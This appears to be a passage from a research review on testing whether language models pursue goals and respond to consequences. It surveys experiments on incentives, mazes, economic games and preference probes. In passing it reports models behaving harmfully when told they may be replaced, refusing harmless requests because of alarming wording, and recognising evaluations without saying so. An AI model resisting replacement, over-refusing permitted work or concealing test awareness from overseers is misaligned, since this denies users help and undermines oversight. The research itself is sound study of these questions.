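To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers test each part of the task separately. In this task, they ask the model to measure a single block, record its errors, and simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it measures as tallest. With five blocks of 5 to 10 cm, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulated builder's towers average 17.3 cm, but the model's own towers average only 16.6 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.6 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.70.

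In the spring of 2025, the researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with 30 random starts for each task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed them to build something than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without doing so.

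This score doesn't measure consequence sensitivity, because the prompt supplies the goal and the experimenter never varies the tower's consequences. The researchers came closer in a further experiment, where they added a line to the model's standing instructions that either urged it to "really go for it" or told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with the first line and worse with the second, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed. The second line includes a claim about consequences, but it also discourages effort, and a model trained to follow instructions may just have complied. A cleaner test would tell the model that nobody will ever look at the tower, without advising it how hard to try.

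Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They added ten messages to the start of more than 1,300 tasks and compared the responses with those to the tasks alone. One message promised $1,000 for success, while others threatened a loss or a punishment. A "futility" message said that the task was probably too hard, that the model's effort would make no real difference and that there was no point in trying hard. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

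The discouraging messages shortened the responses and lowered their quality, as scored by another language model. Rewards and encouragement had mixed effects across models. In every model except Llama, the threat of losing money raised effort and performance more than the promise of gaining it. The futility message resembles a cut link, since effort that makes no difference has no consequences, but it has the same flaw as "why bother".

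Nahum and colleagues also offered the models pairs of tasks and attached a message to one task in each pair, chosen at random. The models avoided tasks described as futile and favoured tasks that carried either a reward or a threat of punishment. An agent that could escape the threat by picking the other task should have done so. The models may have assumed that skipping the task would count as failing it, or taken the threat as a sign that the user particularly wanted the task done.

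In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) used a better control, because both of their prompts discussed money. In one prompt they promised the models a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer, and in the other they told them there would be no payment or bonus. They gave 23 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times per condition. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the bonus and 68.1% without it. With 3,680 answers in each condition, random error could easily produce a gap of one percentage point, so there is no sign that the bonus affected accuracy.

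The experiment is good evidence that promising money doesn't make these models more accurate, but weaker evidence about consequence sensitivity. Average accuracy was already 100% on addition and at least 90% on three other tasks, which left little room for improvement. Both prompts asked the model to be as accurate as possible, so a model sensitive to the bonus might have performed just as well without it. Belotti and colleagues also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, so a model couldn't reason for much longer in response to the bonus.

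The paper's explanation is that a language model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That can't be right in general, because a model that reasons before answering can write more or less, and the messages in the previous experiment changed the length of responses. A simpler explanation is that a language model has no use for money, and that the promise changed no other consequence of a correct answer.

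In two further conditions, Belotti and colleagues told the models that they were human participants. Accuracy was 68.6% both with and without the bonus. Payment usually makes people try harder, so a model that accurately predicted human behavior should have done better when offered the bonus. The models did not imitate this extra effort, at least on these tasks.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes inert incentives, which only restate in words an objective the model already has, from binding incentives, which change the rewards within the task, for example by subtracting an expected penalty. Inert incentives had almost no effect in four simulated environments. According to the paper, this doesn't show that incentives in general have no effect on models. A test of consequence sensitivity should therefore change what an action leads to within the task, instead of attaching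 a reward from outside.

### Useless keys and internal plans

Arghal and colleagues made changes of both kinds in their grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B. They swapped the start and the goal, and they also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids. These changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length, and none of them significantly affected the model's performance. They do alter which moves lead to the goal, much as moving the cheese did for the mouse, but "left" still moves the model left. Changing the link itself would mean making "left" move the model right, as Hershberger's apparatus reversed the effect of the chicks' steps.

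Removing the door did change an action's consequences, because it made the key useless. In a related test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If nothing had biased it toward one route, it would have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% on a matching grid without the key, but with about a hundred runs of each, that difference could easily be chance.

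A model that heads the wrong way may have misread the grid, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. They trained probes, small classifiers that take this activity as input, to identify the contents of every square. Using activity from just before the model began its reasoning, the probes were correct about 75% of the time. The positions they predicted for the model and the goal were usually within two squares of the true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the grid the probes recovered. Some of those matches must be due to chance, but many of the mistakes probably came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

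Other probes predicted the model's coming moves. After the reasoning, they identified the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, they predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains at least a rough plan.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid with a different goal or starting position. Changing one layer had no effect, and the model's choices shifted only when they changed all the layers at once. They regard the causal connection between the recovered maps and the model's behaviour as an open question. Even a firm connection wouldn't show whether the model is an agent or a predictor, because a system that predicts a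 skilled player's moves also needs a map and a plan.

### Stipulated pain and pleasure

In an early experiment with stated stakes, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) asked nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points, with the aim of getting as many points as possible. The researchers then told the models that picking 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, and varied its stated strength from 1 to 10. They ran each version 50 times. In a control without any pain, every model picked 3 every time.

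Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the pain was mild and stopped once it passed a certain level. Each step up the pain scale multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of picking 3 by about 0.06, enough to lower the probability from 99% to 26% in two steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, an older Google model, avoided the pain at every level. In a second experiment, picking 2 brought pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points for strong pleasure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever did.

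The numerical scale is the best feature of this design because prompts for neighbouring levels of pain differ only in a number, so they are less likely to suggest different kinds of author than a prompt with pain and one without. But the pain was always attached to the highest number. A model that simply chose the middle option more often as prompts became more alarming could therefore seem to be avoiding pain. Attaching the pain to 2 in half of the prompts would have tested for this, as would stating that the pain would follow whichever number the model picked.

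When the researchers described the pain in words, Command R+ and Claude 3 Opus avoided "excruciating" pain less than "extremely intense" pain. Command R+ moved away from 3 as the pain rose to "extremely intense", but went back to it when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than a tenth with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged how severe the words were. If so, the mistake would have distorted an agent's preferences and a predictor's guesses in the same way.

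Keeling and colleagues don't claim that their results show sentience, because a model could represent how strongly pain motivates people, and imitate them, without being motivated by pain itself. A model that was only good at predicting human choices would still accept mild pain for an extra point and refuse severe pain. Fortune (2025) reported that models from several leading companies often behaved harmfully in tests where they learned that they might be replaced, but a high rate under one condition can't show how much of the behaviour the threat caused.

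### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

When GPT-4 refused to translate a text after the user had named its hazardous subject, it may have been reacting to the words alone. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested how often models react this way. They wrote 600 requests in 150 sets of four. Each request paired a background sentence that sounded alarming or calm with a question whose answer would be harmful or harmless. As an example of a misleading word, they give "kill" in "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

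They counted two kinds of error on requests whose wording didn't match the outcome: answering a harmful question because it was worded calmly, and refusing a harmless one because it was worded alarmingly. The results for four of the twelve models were as follows.

| Model | Answered a harmful request in calm wording | Refused a harmless request in alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 65% |
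| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |

All twelve models fell between refusing on wording alone, which would produce both errors every time, and judging outcomes perfectly, which would produce neither. Their refusals depended to some extent on the question, but clearly also on how alarming the background was.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason makes the problem worse, mainly through more refusals of harmless requests. One pair of models fits this conclusion, with the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B refusing harmless requests 38% of the time and the reasoning version 57% of the time. But the three distilled DeepSeek models, which also reason, did so less than 10% of the time and mostly erred by answering harmful requests. The effect seems to depend on how a developer trains the model rather than on reasoning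 itself.

These requests don't test consequence sensitivity directly, because the researchers could change the outcome only by writing a different question. If alarming background sentences produce refusals this often, a statement about dying fish could change a model's answer even when the outcome plays no part in the choice, giving a strong false signal of consequence sensitivity. A direct test would keep the question the same and change what a program does with the answer.

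### Games with changed prizes

Economic games assign each outcome a numerical payoff, so an experimenter can change the stakes by editing one number. Experimenters first need to check whether a model uses the payoffs at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger models among the four tested cooperated nearly all the time when the actions were labeled Cooperate and Defect, whatever the payoffs were. When the labels were Circle and Square, all four models played a noisy mixture of the two actions.

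The smaller model, with eight billion parameters, made the opposite choice but had a similar weakness. It cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the game, which on its own might suggest that the model was pursuing its own payoff. But when the researchers presented identical payoffs as a neutral task, it cooperated 100% of the time.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by ten changed how often five widely used commercial models cooperated. An experimenter could mistake this for a response to higher stakes. The paper claims that the correct effect is exactly zero, because the multiplication leaves every comparison between payoffs unchanged. That is true only if the payoffs measure how much the player values each outcome. If they are sums of money, ten times the money may not be worth ten times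 as much, and an agent might have a good reason to play differently.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, altered the payoffs so that the usual answer was no longer the best one. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally neither gets anything if the second player rejects the offer, so accepting any offer above zero earns that player more points than rejecting it, although people often reject low offers. The altered rule gives the second player 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wants points should reject every offer below 40.

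Twelve fairly small open models faced nine offers between 10 and 50 points, with 20 games for each offer under each rule. Only R1-Distill, the one model specially trained in reasoning, responded as the new payoffs required. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two others moved their limit only partway. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it more points. People playing the ordinary game are often said to reject offers below about a third of the total, so Bin Tareaf interprets the model's limit as a remembered one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, even offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

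Qwen3-32B also seemed to follow a familiar pattern of play rather than the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better in every round. The model never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in the tenth in 32% of games. People tend to defect at the end of the ordinary game, where defecting earns more points, but in this version it could only lower the model's score.

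Bin Tareaf argues that only a limit that moves with the incentive is evidence of anything like a preference. That is a reasonable minimum, but both passes and failures are hard to interpret. A model that failed may have had a preference for points but been unable to work out which choice earned more. R1-Distill may have passed by treating the prompt as an arithmetic problem, without any preference for points. Superficial features of the prompt also had large effects. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

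Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, comes closest to a full swap of outcomes on current models. The game is a variant of matching pennies, in which one player, Row, earns more by matching the other player, Column. Foster changed only Row's prize for matching on one of the two actions. At the lowest stakes, Row's earnings were

| Row's action | If Column plays Left | If Column plays Right |
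|---|---|---|
| Top | $20, $40 or $80 | $10 |
| Bottom | $10 | $20 |

If Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Top and Bottom are both worth $15 on average when the changing prize is $20. When the prize is $80, Top is worth $45 and Bottom is still worth $15.

Foster replaced the action names Top and Bottom with neutral letters, such as J and F. He used three pairs of letters, assigned each pair to the actions both ways round, and listed the actions in both orders, which made twelve versions of each prompt. The prompt described the earnings but included no instruction to maximise them. The six models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. For each prize and role, Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open model and 360 from each of the other three.

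When the prize was at its highest multiple and the models could reason before answering, they chose Top in between 95% and 99.7% of replies. On average, then, a model picks J at least 95% of the time when J stands for Top and at most 5% of the time when F does. The estimated swap effect is therefore between about 0.90 and 0.99, which is much larger than the 0.36 in the pond example and cannot be explained by the letters or their order.

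The controls mattered a lot at the lowest multiple, where the two actions were equally good. One open model, Gemma 4, chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. Its average was exactly 50% only because Foster had put each action first half the time.

Reasoning also changed the result. When Gemma 4 had to answer at once, with a basic prize of $100, it still chose the first action every time at the middle multiple and switched mostly to Top only at the highest. Answering at once may hide a response to consequences that appears when the model can compare them first. It is equally possible that reasoning creates the response, because after a written comparison of two sums, one answer is the obvious way to continue.

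The main difficulty is still that a model could produce these results by predicting what the depicted author would choose. The prompt presents the model as a participant in a study. In an earlier experiment with the same ratios between prizes, 96% of people chose Top. A model that predicted those people perfectly would have a swap effect of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, which is within the range for the six models. Foster paid the models nothing and didn't include a condition in which the earnings stayed the same whatever the model chose.

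Another of Foster's conditions, which let the models draw random numbers, makes the preference for the larger prize look less stable. In the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, Row chooses Top half the time, however large the prize is. Claude Haiku 5.5 drew random numbers in nearly every game and came close to this equilibrium. Raising the prize from its lowest to its highest multiple increased its choice of Top by only about 3 percentage points, compared with at least 45 without random numbers. Gemma 4 rarely drew random numbers when the prize was high, and kept choosing Top.

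A player who wants money could produce either pattern. If Column expects Row to go for the $80 and plays Left only one time in eight, Top is worth (80 + 7 × 10)/8 = $18.75 and Bottom is worth (10 + 7 × 20)/8 = $18.75, so Row loses nothing by choosing at random. A model's best choice depends on what it expects its opponent to do, and a change in its choices could reflect a change in that expectation. Another player is therefore less suitable for this test than a program with fixed rules.

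Foster also compared basic prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. No model's average choices changed by more than 4.4 percentage points when the prize increased tenfold. This contrasts with the effects of scaling in the prisoner's dilemma, and suggests that the size of this false signal varies with the game and the prompt.

In all these games, the model learned the payoffs by reading them. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the opponent's strategy halfway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma without announcing it. The same move has different consequences against an opponent that punishes defection than against one that ignores it. The models adjusted their play in response to the opponent's moves, though more slowly than people did. This experiment doesn't rely on stating the new consequences, but a good predictor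 of human players would also adjust to them.

### Which controls each experiment used

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, has run the full test, which would combine a swap of outcomes between arbitrary labels, a cut link and an author who can't know the stakes. No experiment has yet included such an author. Foster's design needs the fewest additions. A sentence promising the same payment whatever the model chose could cut the link, and a document by an unaware author could replace the description of the study. The table also includes three experiments from earlier sections.

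| Experiment | Outcomes swapped | Link cut | Arbitrary labels | Main explanation still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | No | No | No | Following advice about effort |
| Arghal and colleagues | Start and goal only | Yes, for the key | No | Following the task's instructions |
| Nahum and colleagues | Message moved between tasks | Partly, by the futility message | No | Treating the message as an instruction |
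| Belotti and colleagues | No | No | No | Little room for a bonus to improve accuracy |
| Keeling and colleagues | No | No | No | Imitating people who avoid pain |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | No | Reacting to the wording of the question |
| *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* | No | No | Yes | Recognising a familiar game |
| Bin Tareaf, ultimatum game | Payoff for rejecting changed | No | No | Solving the prompt as a sum |
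| Foster | Yes | No | Yes | Predicting human players |
| Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 transcripts | No | Yes | No | Chance, with one transcript per condition |
| Marks and colleagues, coin tosses | Yes | No | Nearly | Predicting stories that favour the Assistant |
| Shkolnikov, insider trading | Yes | Yes | No | Wording of the sentence about the manager |

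## What an adaptive response shows

If the model's answer in the full pond test depends on which letter drains the pond, the model may have its own goal of keeping the fish alive. Or it may be predicting an author who has that goal, following an instruction or, if its output is a forecast, correctly allowing for the forecast's effects. If the answer stays the same, the model may lack that goal, or it may have misread the rules, disbelieved them, valued both outcomes equally or recognised the test.

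### When the answer changes

The easiest explanation to check is that the model is following an instruction. If the prompt includes an instruction to protect the fish, the experimenter can replace it with one to drain the pond. If the model's choice flips, it took its goal from the prompt, as GPT-4 presumably did when instructed to make a user say "banana". If the model spares the fish regardless of the instruction, the preference comes from somewhere else, though possibly only from the Assistant character that its developers trained it to play.

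Forecasts need a different check. An accurate forecaster should assign a higher probability to "fall" when the fund's selling program is on. A forecaster that assigns a lower one is either mistaken about the market or giving up accuracy for something else. This would be the case if the program raised the true chance of a fall from 0.6 to 0.7 and the forecast dropped from 0.6 to 0.5.

The depicted author's goals are harder to rule out, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on doing so. The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that the model is an agent that cares about the fish and an 80% chance that it is a predictor. If the depicted author knows about the pond, the answer shifts for 90% of such agents and 60% of predictors. After a shift,

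P(agent | shift) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

Now suppose the author can't know about the pond, like the pupil who filled in a quiz in 1962. Fewer agents shift, say 70%, because some of them ignore a note that has nothing to do with the quiz. But only 5% of predictors shift, so

P(agent | shift) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.78

| Test | Agents that shift | Predictors that shift | P(agent) after a shift | P(agent) after no shift |
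|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author knows the stakes | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Author can't know the stakes | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| Author can't know, but the model often forgets this | 70% | 30% | 37% | 10% |

The 78% depends heavily on how often the model's own knowledge leaks into the pupil's answers. In the last row, where it leaks often, the unaware author adds little.

Repeating the test with another unaware author helps much only if the two tests can go wrong for different reasons. If their errors are independent, a second shift raises the probability that the model is an agent from 78% to 98%. But a predictor that leaked knowledge to a pupil will probably leak it to a medieval monk as well. If 80% of the predictors that shifted the first time shift again, compared with 90% of the agents, the second shift raises the probability only to 80%.

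### When it doesn't change

In the ordinary test, where the author knows the stakes, the absence of a shift is stronger evidence than a shift. It divides the odds that the system is an agent by four, whereas a shift multiplies them by only 1.5. But the absence of a shift is evidence only against an agent that cares about the fish. A system that cared only about share prices would be an agent in the causal sense and would still answer at random.

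A model can also care about the fish without preferring either outcome. If draining the pond would irrigate a poor farmer's field, its concern for the farmer might balance its concern for the fish. The experimenter could test for this by raising the number of fish from ten to ten thousand, which should make the model prefer to save them if it cares about each one. Questions in separate conversations can reveal whether the model misread the rules, but disbelief is harder to detect, particularly when the model suspects the whole situation is a test.

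*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show why a model's silence about being evaluated doesn't establish that it is unaware of it. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 detected evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Neither measure shows how often a model recognised a test while it was answering, because it may notice without saying so, and asking it afterwards may introduce the idea.

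Looking inside the model hasn't settled the matter yet. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, simple classifiers could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the classifier scored a random evaluation prompt higher than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. But a classifier could do this by detecting the style of exam questions, even if the model never concluded that it was being tested.

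To get a better label, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. None of the three families of interpretability methods they tried reliably predicted the sign from the model's earlier activity. The trained model put the sign in 91% of its answers to MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and in 8% of its answers to ordinary users' messages. It almost never used the sign on a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, so lettered options alone don't lead it to take a prompt for a test. It would be hard to guess in advance whether a model will recognize the pond prompt as a test.

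Recognising a test also doesn't have a predictable effect on a model's behaviour. In the research that Donnelly and colleagues review, one group changed safety-related behaviour by altering models' internal awareness of being tested, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another group added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

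A null result is weaker evidence against agency if recognising the test leads a model to dismiss the stakes. Suppose that an agent recognises the unaware-author test 45.5% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did in the institute's interactions, and then ignores the fish. The share of agents that shift drops from 70% to 0.7 × 0.545, or about 38%, and the probability that a model that doesn't shift is an agent becomes 14% instead of 7%.

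Recognizing a test could also create a shift. A model that thinks the prompt is testing its kindness may choose the letter that spares the fish because that is the right answer. Cutting the link wouldn't reveal this, because neither letter is kinder once the program is off. A better test would first measure which of two harmless tasks the model usually prefers, then let its choice of letter determine which one it receives next, since neither task is obviously the right answer.

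### Whose preference it is

A shift that survives these checks shows that some preference influences the output, but it may belong to the depicted author. One way to separate the two is to give the author opposite goals. Suppose that the swap effect is 0.60 when the author loves fish and −0.40 when the author hates them. If both authors feel equally strongly and the model's own preference simply adds to theirs, the authors' contributions cancel in the average:

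model's own effect = (0.60 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.10

This is only a rough estimate. A model with no preference of its own would give the same result if it had learned to portray fish haters less convincingly than fish lovers. The experimenter would need to find a similar leftover effect with many kinds of author, task and wording, and show that it disappears when the link is cut.

The coin experiment by Marks and colleagues comes close to measuring the leftover directly, because the user who reports the toss has no stated preference and the coin is supposed to be fair. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated it with 13 open models and their pretrained versions. Each model saw 400 prompts, which paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and balanced both the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. The measure was

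bias = P(side that leads to the harmless task) − P(side that leads to the harmful task)

The pretrained models had a bias near zero, except the largest Qwen model, which had a mild one. After later training, the bias was 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 in Qwen 2.5 14B, meaning that the Qwen model gave the harmless side a probability of about 83%. The bias grew with model size within each family, except in one small Gemma model, where it was slightly negative.

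Nguyen also found that the bias appeared in one version of the open model OLMo when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse chat replies. It never appeared in a sister model trained on pairs of stronger and weaker reasoning. Other researchers had trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, and these leaned slightly towards the harmful task instead. That training didn't target the users' words, so it gave the models no reason to expect different users. The bias seems to depend on the Assistant's character, even in text that the Assistant isn't writing.

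Nguyen concludes that the results can't separate two of Marks and colleagues' explanations, leakage of the Assistant's traits and a preference in the model itself. For the causal test, I think a missing control matters more than which of these is right. In that control, the user could add that the coin is just for fun and that a third task will come next whichever side it lands on. If the bias remained, the model would be associating pleasant tasks with winning sides rather than responding to what the toss decides.

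Internal evidence currently favours the view that a model's preferences change with the character it plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's choices between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, then trained a probe to predict its preferences from its internal activity. In Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's preferences on new tasks. The researchers also added the direction the probe had found to the model's activity on one task's words and subtracted it from the activity on the other's. Depending on the strength of this change, the model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time.

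The same direction also predicted preferences when a prompt gave Gemma a different character. An evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the probe trained on the Assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. The probe's scores were higher for harmful tasks than for benign ones when the character was evil, and lower when it was the Assistant. So this part of the network appears to represent what the current character favours. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference that all the characters shared, as one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing them, and found no clear sign of one.

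That is evidence against a hidden agent in Gemma, but not strong evidence about larger models. In Qwen-3.5-122B, adding the direction didn't control choices in the same way. A probe trained on the Assistant was also essentially uninformative about a version of the model that the researchers had trained to be a sadist.

Marks and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence against hidden goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file. A model with its own goals behind the Assistant might have shown some sign of them there, and the researchers say they usually see none. One exception is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a document of instructions for making anthrax, although nobody had addressed the Assistant.

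Some models may not be able to represent another author well enough for such tests. The post *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* describes attempts to make two open models continue a user's message. Qwen 3 32B could maintain a user's simplified English and human identity, but Gemma 4 31B typically repeated one word endlessly or started writing like the Assistant. An experimenter who gave Gemma the 1962 quiz might therefore be testing the Assistant instead of the pupil.

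### Goals, plans and danger

Even a preference that clearly belongs to the model may not be a stable goal. Suppose the swap effects in five settings are 0.6, −0.5, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.1. The model responds strongly to the consequence in four of them, but the average effect is only 0.04 because the model spares the fish in some settings and kills them in others. A stable goal would produce effects in the same direction across settings and throughout a long task.

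Choosing one letter also requires no plan. To test for planning, an experimenter would need to set a task whose early steps bring no benefit unless the model completes the later ones, and then change what the last step achieves. Pursuing an outcome may take very little planning, though. In another example of the router view, Marks and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is trained to keep users talking and switches between characters until one holds the user's attention.

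How dangerous a system is depends on which outcomes it favours and what it can affect. A model that changes its answer to avoid a fatal dose is sensitive to consequences, and that sensitivity makes patients safer. A predictor with no preferences could kill someone if somebody connected it to a drug pump and asked it to continue a story about a poisoner.

The causal definition doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice, the observer's model of the system is

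π_β(choice) proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

where β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(choice) − log(1 / number of options) ]

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best β is log 2, which makes the imagined mouse also go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the real mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score,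 because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MEG has a practical advantage over the algorithms in *Discovering Agents*. MacDermott and colleagues draw the same causal model of a mouse with and without mechanism variables, and show that the older algorithms find an agent only in the version that has them. MEG doesn't require the modeller to label variables as mechanisms, so the modeller doesn't have to decide whether a language model's prompt is one.

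The MEG score depends heavily on the choice of outcome, however. Any system that always gives the same reply to the same prompt can get the highest score if the outcome is its own reply, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. In the pond test, the outcome should be whether the fish live. The earlier predictor, which spared them 68% of the time, scores about 0.07 for that outcome. An agent that behaved identically would get the same score, because MEG measures behaviour and can't show whether the goal is the model's or the author's.

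MEG is also zero for any outcome that the system can't influence. This is sensible, but it means the score can't replace the cut-link control. Once the experimenter had turned the program off, a model's MEG for the fish would be zero whether or not it kept choosing the supposedly kind letter. The experimenter would have to compare the model's choices with the program on and off to notice the habit.

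### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a score shows only how well the researcher's chosen formal model fits a system.

One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching as well as possible. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes every system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They acknowledge that MEG is zero in this case, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed.

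That reply doesn't seem damaging. When the highest and lowest possible scores are both zero, the situation provides no evidence about the goal, and a good measure should reflect that. The experimenter can learn more by putting cheese back in the grid and moving it around. In another of their examples, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. This resembles the lottery in Kenton and colleagues' account, which was a useful control because the mouse's choice made no difference.

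Their argument from granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. It is generally hard to tell a goal with several conditions from one that adds a further condition, and nobody could list every condition in advance. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

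The best way to tell candidate goals apart is to build situations in which they call for different actions. If the mouse is hungry, an experimenter can feed it first and see whether it still runs. If it may be looking for something yellow, the experimenter can put a yellow sponge on one side and white cheese on the other. Adams and Dickinson used this approach when they gave rats an aversion to one food but not another. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that a system's true goals should keep predicting its behaviour when the environment changes, while goals that merely happened to fit should stop predicting it.

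Their own experiments show that even a passive measure can sometimes detect a narrower goal. In a small grid, they enlarged the target region from one square to three and gave the system the best policy each time. The score for reaching the region fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they instead used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The system was heading for the nearest squares, a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

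Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a good reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights, but it doesn't show that goals can't be detected in a network's activity. Gilg and colleagues predicted a model's preferences from its activity quite well, although their results depended on the character the model was playing.

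The objection still holds in part, because every experiment rules out a finite number of alternatives and researchers have to choose which ones to test. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Changing the consequences rules out some of these descriptions, but choosing among the rest requires a further principle, such as a preference for goals that predict well in new situations. The practical disagreement is smaller than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests, because they accept that such measures can be useful when researchers state their assumptions.

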